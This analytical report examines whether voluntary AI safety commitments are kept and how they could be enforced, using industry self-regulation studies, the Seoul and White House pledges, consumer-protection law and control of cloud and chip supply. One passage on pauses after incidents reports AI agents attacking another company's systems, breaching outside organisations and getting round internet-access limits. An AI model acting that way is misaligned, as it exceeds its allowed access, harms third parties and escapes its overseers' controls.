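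The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emissions levels. A company could meet its duty to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

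In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked. They used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

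Companies that joined polluted more than others of their size and type, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for differences between companies that did not change over time, but few companies joined or left, so this test might have missed a real difference. The study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

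The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a chart of members' emissions alone would have looked like a success. Dirtier companies tended to join, whereas von Stein suspected that the IMF attracted well-behaved governments. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies used membership as insurance, because they gained the most from looking like cleaner companies and could claim after an accident to have followed accepted practice.

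Later research is more mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using a method designed to correct for companies' choice to join, and found that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found fewer accidents at members' plants. One plausible reason is that an accident hurts the company that has it, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. An AI developer may similarly take more care to prevent failures that damage its own business than those that mainly harm others.

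From 2005 the association required members to have an outside body certify them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) also found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Monitoring may have added little because, if a code requires a waste programme but no particular reduction, an honest certifier can approve a plant that pollutes as much as before.

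The American nuclear industry's self-regulation did better, according to research that King and Lenox cite. Its institute inspected power stations itself and twice reported its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies and less competition. King and Lenox conclude that such schemes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who can see what a company does and have no interest in making it look good. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, adds that effective programmes tend to combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

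### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The most detailed study of AI developers' promises concerns eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They include testing models before release, reporting the models' limits and protecting their weights, which are the numerical values a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

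Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, two of the researchers separately looked for evidence the company had made public by the end of 2024 that it had met each indicator. The average score was 52 per cent, according to the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

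Companies scored worst on weight security, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, three met two of the three security indicators, and two met one.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company can keep a promise without publishing proof. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish what they had done, and companies have good reason to hide the details of their security from thieves. Suppose ten companies promise to guard their model weights and six do. Two of the six publish evidence, and one company that did not keep the promise scores as well because it publishes an impressive policy document. The disclosure score is 30 per cent, although 60 per cent of the companies have kept the promise. If the other four companies that kept it publish their practices a year later, the score rises to 70 per cent without any change in security.

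High scores can also reflect low depth. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is a form of advertising. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories, who include all six Forum members, did better because the commitments already fitted their business. Without a record of how each company behaved before it signed, nobody can tell how much the commitments changed its conduct.

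The study does support one part of the managerial account. The two scorers disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements (about 24 per cent), and Wang and colleagues cite ambiguous wording as a main reason. Companies promised, for example, to "empower" their trust and safety teams. If two researchers with the same documents cannot agree whether a company has done so, its managers may not know either. Clearer wording would remove ambiguity as an excuse, but would not give a reluctant company a reason to act.

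### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. In the most demanding part of the text, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company promises to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep a model's risk below them.

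The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen had not met every part of the promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published policies. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six signatories that had published none, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

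Twelve of the twenty companies, or 60 per cent, published a framework, but some of them had little left to do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Without those three, nine of seventeen companies published a framework, or 53 per cent. Some of the nine might have done so anyway as the practice spread, but a written deadline and a public list of companies that had not published probably prompted a few, much as the Paris Agreement's committee may have prompted countries to submit overdue climate plans.

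Each developer also decides how much to require of itself, as states do under the Paris Agreement. A developer that sets its thresholds very high can keep the Seoul promise without holding back a model. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assess what the twelve frameworks contain, because counting published documents would not measure their depth.

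### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer do so without a significant lead over a competitor. In the earlier example's terms, Anthropic would now accept a loss of 3 from pausing but not a loss of 9.

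While its safeguards are adequate, a developer can keep a pledge to pause without giving anything up, so years without a breach are weak evidence that it is willing to stop. The enforcement account best explains Anthropic's change to its pledge. Nobody had offered to penalise Anthropic for dropping the pledge or to restrain its rivals if it kept it, and the new exception concerns those rivals. A managerial scholar could compare this to treaty parties openly revising their terms when circumstances change, though treaty parties need one another's agreement to alter a shared rule and Anthropic needed nobody's. The Seoul clause that Anthropic signed in 2024 also makes no exception for a close competitor.

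### Pauses after incidents

Developers did stop some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic reported that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models breached other organisations' systems. In September, OpenAI paused more training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access.

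The pauses show that competition does not always prevent a developer from stopping. It is harder to say whether they count as compliance, because that requires a promise that called for them. If the Seoul promise called for them because the risks had passed the companies' own thresholds, we would still need to know what the companies would have done without outside pressure. A developer has its own reasons to halt a system it cannot control, since it can neither rely on the system nor safely sell it. It also has to expect outside pressure from lawsuits and official investigations. Both sets of reasons were present at once, so the removal test gives no clear answer.

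A better test would be a failure that only the developer knew about. OpenAI's September incident came close because it happened inside a training run, but by then politicians and journalists were watching the company closely. The pauses also followed visible accidents, whereas Anthropic dropped a promise to stop before an accident happened. At that stage, a developer has less evidence to show its investors, and its rivals have no similar failure to deal with.

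### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It lists four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding".

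The accord's wording is weak on its most important point, the adoption of its four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of national security agreements with companies points out that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt them. Nobody can prove such a statement false, and the negotiator finds the word "will" only where the signatories promise to meet regularly. However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a firmer sentence near the end: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The text therefore contains a commitment, but it sets no dates and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, no common auditor or method of testing.

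Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 |
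| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The meeting was managerial clarification in a limited sense, because the parties discussed a vague text and made parts of it specific with no threat of punishment. An observer can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. But the meeting clarified when companies should act far more than what they should achieve. The published terms do not define an adequate control, specify who counts as independent or require a company to publish the auditor's findings, and the promise about the board is still only an aim.

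Other federal rules on AI testing have been unclear for a different reason, which is that some companies are not allowed to read them. A managerial process cannot remove the ambiguity for those companies. Nolan reported that the White House kept its model evaluation framework private after reviewing it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and that smaller developers objected.

The managerial and enforcement accounts both predict that all six companies will meet the December deadline, because hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, so meeting it would not show which account is right. Their predictions would differ if an auditor found a serious fault just before an important release. The managerial account predicts that most companies would delay the release and fix the fault once they understood it, while the enforcement account predicts that a company with a close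 rival would release the model unless someone could penalise it. The history of Responsible Care gives some reason to expect little from auditors who have no fixed standard to apply and no regulator to support them.

### How a pledge takes root in a company

A company can internalise a pledge through its governance, its staff's convictions or its daily routines. The accord's board committee is an example of governance. It could let safety staff reach people with authority over the chief executive, but a board's formal powers may be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The board had not accused him of breaking a safety pledge, so the case shows only that a board with formal authority may be unable to enforce a decision that staff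 and investors oppose.

Staff can also push a company towards restraint. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. The pledge had lasted almost seven years, but Google could withdraw it without a staff vote.

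If minutes showed that a board committee had held back a profitable model because of an auditor's private report, that would be good evidence, by the test used for states, that the developer had internalised a pledge.

Legislators can make a pledge harder to withdraw by turning it into law. This is legal internalisation for a state but external leverage for a company, because the law comes from outside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report certain dangers, which strengthens the staff's position. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring add that Illinois requires safety audits, and that California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating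 AI auditors.

California's law makes a developer's own promises enforceable but largely lets the developer decide how demanding they are. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law might not have prevented a change like Anthropic's. The penalty is at most $1 million for each violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes.

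The EU's AI Act sets more of the duties itself. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For the same company, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Such a fine could outweigh the gain from a breach if the Commission can detect the breach and is willing to act.

The accord's signatories say only that it may make sense to codify its steps over time. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with many of the same elements. If it passes, the accord may come to require little beyond the law, as happened with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Quality Digest reports that 87 per cent of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 per cent did by 2002. A pledge that loses depth in this way may still have succeeded if it gave legislators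 a standard to copy.

### Consumer-protection law

Regulators may be able to enforce some promises without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices.

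The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary promises about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook paid no fine but accepted an order that made its promise a legal duty. In 2019 the company paid $5 billion for breaking that order.

Safety promises are harder to enforce this way. A developer makes a false statement of fact if it claims to have hired an outside auditor when it has not, but expresses an opinion if it says it "believes" companies "should" hire one. The accord's sentence that the companies "are committed" falls between the two, and could be deceptive if a signatory never meant to keep the commitment. A company that meant what it said and later changed its policy in public, as Anthropic did, has a much better defence.

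The people harmed may also not be the people deceived, which would weaken a deception case. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework probably did not choose it because its developer keeps the model's weights secure, and Hugging Face was not deceived as a customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The FTC could instead argue that careless development is unfair, but it would then have to prove that the carelessness caused consumers substantial harm, that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that no benefits outweighed it.

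On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. An inquiry can change companies' conduct before any penalty, because they have to preserve records and explain what they did. But the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the government's Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. That second goal may make the FTC hesitate to press developers, as the EU hesitated to press Hungary when it needed Hungary's vote.

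The December dates could make the FTC's task easier. Once a company announces that it has an auditor, a monitoring team and working controls, investigators can check those factual claims against its contracts and internal records.

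## Control of cloud and chip supply as a means of enforcement

A compute provider can suspend a customer's access to its chips within minutes, while an FTC investigation can take years. A developer that rents those chips could then no longer train new models or run the ones it sells. Several researchers have proposed using this dependence to enforce laws and treaties on AI. A supplier could also use it to hold a developer to a voluntary commitment.

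### Who makes, sells and rents AI chips

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. Three firms produce the fast memory that sits beside those processors. Developers then buy or rent the finished chips.

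| Stage | Main suppliers | What they can observe | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | Which factories have its machines | New machines, parts and repairs |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (processors); SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron (memory) | How many chips or memory units each customer orders | Production |
| Design and sale | Nvidia, AMD | The first buyer, but often not later ones | New chips and technical support |
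| Rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | The customer's account, chips, hours, power use and network traffic | Access to running chips |
| Export licensing | US Commerce Department | What exporters declare | Permission to ship |

A compute provider can cut off one customer, whereas a halt at TSMC would hurt every developer that uses its chips, including those that had kept their promises. A provider's cutoff would also take effect sooner. If Nvidia stopped selling to a developer, the chips the developer already had would keep working for years, and it would fall behind only gradually as its rivals installed newer ones.

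If a developer lost all its rented computing power, its customers would also be hurt. A bank that uses the developer's model to answer queries would lose the service that day, though it had broken no promise. The provider could limit this harm by stopping new training first and leaving the existing service running. The developer would then keep its current income but could not train its next model.

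### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange. Providers collect this information for billing and to detect fraud (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). They can also use it to estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's code.

The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of this in practice, and a customer uses 10,000 chips for 700 hours, or about 29 days, the bill will show 7 million chip-hours. Multiplying this by 3,600 seconds per hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second gives roughly 10²⁵, so the cloud provider would know that the customer had probably reached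 the threshold.

The estimate fails if the customer divides the work among providers. If three providers split it equally, each sees a third of the total, about 3.4 × 10²⁴. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for warnings at set fractions of the threshold. A warning at one quarter would alert all three providers, but a customer could avoid it by splitting the work equally among five. The providers would have to combine their records to see the whole run.

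Software can also help distinguish AI training from other computing work. In tests that Ansari cites, classifiers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who try to disguise their training.

Billing records do not show whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities or told the truth about the results. To enforce such a commitment, a provider would need someone else, such as an auditor or regulator, to judge whether the developer had kept it.

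### Making access conditional

One way to connect a commitment to the supply of chips would be to require a certificate from an independent auditor. The arrangement could work in five steps:

1. The developer and its provider write into their contract that the developer must hold a valid certificate to rent more than, say, 10,000 chips.
2. An auditor checks the developer's safety practices against a published standard and issues the certificate.
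3. The provider confirms that the certificate is valid before it supplies the chips, and compares the developer's later use with what it declared.
4. If the auditor withdraws the certificate, the provider asks for an explanation and sets a deadline for correcting the problem.
5. If the developer misses the deadline, the provider refuses additional chips, then suspends training, and stops the whole service only as a last resort.

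The first three steps give the developer a reason to comply before it starts work, and the fourth lets it explain a misunderstanding or get help, in line with the managerial account.

If a law forbids a cloud or chip supplier to serve a developer, the supplier and any competitors under the same law have to stop. A contract usually allows the supplier to suspend service but doesn't require it to, and the developer can sue if the supplier misuses that right. A supplier may also decline to renew a contract, since American law generally lets a company choose its customers. But several suppliers that agreed to boycott a developer would run the same antitrust risk as developers that shut out a rival. A law that binds all suppliers is therefore a much stronger threat than a series of private decisions.

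### The precedent of oil tankers

Governments have enforced rules through a company's suppliers before. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) compares two ways of reducing the oil that tankers deliberately discharged into the sea. After a delivery, crews filled some of the empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out others, then pumped the oily water overboard. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo clung to the tanks, or 400 tons on an average voyage (Mitchell 1995, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*).

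The main treaty, MARPOL, limits these discharges to one part in 15,000 of a tanker's cargo capacity on each ballast voyage. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, the limit is about 7 tons instead of 400. Crews could break the limit far from land, where patrols seldom saw them. If a tanker arrived at an oil-exporting port with clean tanks, inspectors could infer a breach, since the oil must have gone somewhere. But they still had to check the tanks and then pursue a prosecution.

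MARPOL also requires tankers built after 1982 to have separate ballast tanks and a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. The separate tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Careful handling of the oil, by contrast, could save $17,000 per voyage. Much of that saving probably went to the oil companies that owned the cargo, which may be why the independent tanker operators who had to do the work were less interested.

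Tanker operators widely broke the discharge limits, but almost all of them followed the equipment rule. In a book on the same treaties, Mitchell (1994) calls the limits "a failed strategy" and the equipment rule "a successful strategy". The comparison is unusually good because both rules applied to the same countries over the same years and gave owners a strong economic reason to cheat.

The equipment rule worked because, before a tanker went to sea, its owner needed a shipyard to build it, an insurer to cover it, and a classification society, a private body that inspects ships, to certify that it met the required standards. These companies would not normally serve a new tanker that lacked the equipment. If an owner obtained one anyway, any port could discover the missing tanks and detain the ship. Mitchell credits this combination of visibility, credible penalties and existing inspection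 services, and stresses that it prevented breaches instead of only punishing them.

| What helped with tankers | How far it applies to AI developers |
|---|---|
| Inspectors could see whether a ship had the equipment | Providers can see chip use, but not the quality of safety work |
| An owner needed a builder, an insurer and a certifier for every ship | A developer needs chips for every large model, but may already own them |
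| Classification societies already inspected ships | Providers already keep usage records, but AI auditing is new |
| A builder could charge for the extra equipment | A provider loses income when it suspends a customer |
| Ports had a legal right to detain ships | No comparable power backs a developer's voluntary promise |

The private gatekeepers were not always strict. A trade magazine, Maritime Reporter (1992), warned that competition among classification societies would probably let most substandard ships get a certificate from some society. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching government intertanko cracking down on tanker safety* (1994) reported a complaint by William O'Neil, head of the UN's shipping agency, that insurers and classification societies never named the substandard ships they knew about. In 1996 an OECD report found that operating standards still varied greatly, although inspectors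 were checking perhaps more ships than ever.

These problems matter for AI because some promises are harder to check than others, just as a badly trained crew is harder to notice than a missing ballast tank. A gatekeeper can confirm that a company has hired an auditor or installed a monitoring system more easily than it can tell whether the company used good judgement about a dangerous model. If the gatekeeper competes for customers, it may accept a poor effort on the promises that are harder to check.

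The tanker rules also had more political pressure behind them than a company's pledge does. Most shipping states opposed the equipment requirement as a needless expense. They accepted it largely because the United States was proposing double hulls, which would have cost even more.

### Proposals to use computing power

Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and developers. Providers would protect models and data centres from attack, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do and act against those that break the rules. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can work out the type and size of a computing job mainly from information they already hold. They also regard international cooperation as essential, since a developer could otherwise rent chips in a country with weaker rules.

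*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes putting pressure on states instead of companies. A new international organisation would check whether each country regulates its own developers to an agreed minimum standard, and certify those that do. Certified countries could refuse to export AI chips to uncertified ones and ban imports from them of goods that depend on AI. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in a similar way.

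The proposal is also meant to stop governments from leaving enforcement to one another. If one of 30 certified countries wanted to go on selling chips to an uncertified customer, it would normally keep the sale and let the other 29 bear the burden of the ban. But if certification requires a country to enforce the ban, the seller would risk its own trade with those 29. A country as powerful as the United States might still refuse to join, or persuade the organisation to overlook a favoured developer. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which rents out computing power and would be subject to such rules, though the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent employers' views.

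Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres if governments let them in. Timed signals between a chip and servers in known places could eventually verify the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because several small sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a large model together.

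Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six kinds of check that could back one another up:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The methods that rely on people could begin with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect the technical ones to remain open to evasion until engineers solve several problems, such as how to prove that a computer ran only the program its owner declared. All six methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, which includes those of frontier developers but not those of most users.

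The most direct form of enforcement would build the control into the chip itself. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small circuits each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the owner needs a new licence. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. This kind of licence could restrict a developer that owns its chips, which a cloud provider cannot do.

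No company has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. Even if work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, such a system would not be widespread before late 2031. For the next few years, enforcement would have to rely on existing records, contracts and export licences.

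### How the United States has used chip exports

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The restrictions put pressure on China and every company in it, whatever a particular developer has promised. They have also changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set conditions for chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

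In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Among other conditions, sellers had to show that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Buyers had to screen their own customers.

Access to chips can change a company's behaviour. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei to reassure American officials, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which concerned who could use the chips and whether they might reach China. The requirements did not oblige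 either company to test its models for danger or to pause its work.

Export controls on chips do not automatically cover renting, so a Chinese company could use restricted chips in another country over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control such access, and the bill went to the Senate. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. Neither bill was law at the start of February 2026. Nvidia had by then developed location software that customers could choose to install.

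Customer checks have made less progress. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department published a proposal in January 2024, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

The same order set a reporting threshold for groups of linked chips at 10²⁰ calculations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Ansari takes the order as a sign that governments can run such a reporting system, but adds that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to deceive.

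### When cloud providers have cut customers off

In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although Indian law did not require it to. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case shows that a supplier can cut off a customer quickly, but also that the customer can challenge the suspension in its own country's courts.

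Cloud companies have also enforced their own terms. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, in January 2021 because Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. A US judge refused to order Amazon to resume hosting it. Parler was offline for about a month and then returned with another host.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft does not read its customers' files, so it relied on the newspaper's reporting and its own business records. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the data and planned to store it with Amazon.

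These cases show that providers will sometimes give up business to enforce a condition, usually after public attention, and that a customer can recover if it has another supplier. However, none of the customers was a frontier developer or had broken a promise about AI safety.

### One supplier or three

Suppose a developer would gain 6 by releasing a model without a test it had promised, and would lose 20 if it had no computing power for a year. If it has one supplier, which cuts it off for a year after half of all breaches, its expected loss is 10. This is more than the gain, so it runs the test.

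Now suppose the developer divides its work among three suppliers, and each independently decides whether to suspend service, again with an even chance. All three suspend it in one case in eight. In six cases in eight, only one or two do, and the developer moves its work to the rest at a loss of 4. The table compares this with two other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Developer's choice |
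|---|---|---|
| One supplier that acts on half of breaches | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | Keeps the promise |
| Three suppliers that decide separately | 0.125 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 | Breaks the promise |
| Three suppliers that must obey one legal order, which a government issues after half of breaches | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | Keeps the promise |
| One supplier that owns part of the developer and acts on a tenth of breaches | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | Breaks the promise |

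With three separate suppliers, the result depends on how easily the developer can switch between them. If chips are scarce and switching costs 6 instead of 4, the expected loss rises to 7 and the developer keeps its promise. A developer that uses tens of thousands of chips can't replace them as easily as Parler replaced its web host, because data centres take years to build and other customers have already booked much of the space.

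Large developers have nevertheless been adding suppliers. OpenAI, which once depended on Microsoft, signed contracts with Oracle and Amazon in 2025. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. These companies probably wanted more capacity and better prices, but having several suppliers also weakens any one supplier's threat to cut them off.

### Suppliers with a stake in the developer

A supplier that owns part of a developer has to weigh its own losses before cutting the developer off. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the developer's reorganisation in October 2025. If a suspension reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, Microsoft would lose about $27 billion on its shares, as well as the income from renting OpenAI computing power. By late 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google also owned a stake. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up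 to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

These stakes also complicate the distinction between insiders and outsiders. Microsoft is an insider at OpenAI as a shareholder but an outsider as a supplier. OpenAI's compliance would be spontaneous if Microsoft used argument alone to persuade its directors to keep a promise, and induced if Microsoft threatened to withhold chips. An investor may also see more of the company than an ordinary supplier does. It has good reason to prevent an accident that would make its shares worthless, but less reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

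Two signatories of the White House accord, Nvidia and Google, control computing power that other signatories need. The accord's four layers of control do not include withholding it. If Nvidia refused to sell to a signatory that broke the accord, it would lose a large customer, which might switch to AMD's or Google's chips.

Google's position is even more awkward because it develops models, designs chips, rents them out and owns part of Anthropic. If it suspended Anthropic over a safety promise, it would also weaken a competitor, so Anthropic could reasonably doubt the motive even if the complaint was correct. And if Google broke the accord, no cloud company could suspend it in turn, because Google runs its models on its own chips in its own data centres.

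### Chips a supplier cannot reach

Meta and xAI also run large data centres of their own. Cloud providers have little leverage over the work done there, and Nvidia's refusing to sell them new chips would affect it only slowly. Control of cloud supply is therefore a better tool against developers that rent, such as Anthropic, than against the largest technology companies. A rule that applied only to rented chips would also give developers a reason to buy their own.

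Smuggling weakens pressure on states more than pressure on companies. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A prominent American company would struggle to run its business on smuggled chips, because staff, auditors and investors could discover them. A government that wants to help its own developers can hide the chips much more easily.

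Records of who owns AI chips are more complete than records of where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. But Epoch's survey of large data centres identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the total. The missing locations are a less serious problem for voluntary commitments than for a treaty, because the companies that make such commitments are among the known owners.

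Controlling supply also becomes less effective if developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 80,000 chips today, and the number halves every year. It would take 10,000 chips after three years and 1,250 after six. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Many more companies could also afford 1,250 chips, including some that had made no commitments.

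Even if the computing power needed for a given ability falls, frontier developers would still need a great deal of it, because they compete to build the best model and serve millions of users. Control over who can build a particular dangerous ability would therefore weaken sooner than control over the leading companies.

### Whether the commitment is still voluntary

A developer still makes a voluntary commitment when it freely promises to test its models and agrees that its cloud provider may suspend its service if it doesn't, even though the threat of suspension may be why it later complies. States do something similar when they choose to join a treaty with penalties.

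A developer's promise is harder to call voluntary if every provider demands it. The developer can't stay in business without agreeing, even though no law requires it to agree. If a government orders providers to demand the promise, it is voluntary only in form, because the government is regulating the developer through its suppliers. This may be good policy, but legislators should then debate it as regulation. Otherwise, a government could use private contracts to impose a rule without the vote or public reasons that a statute requires.

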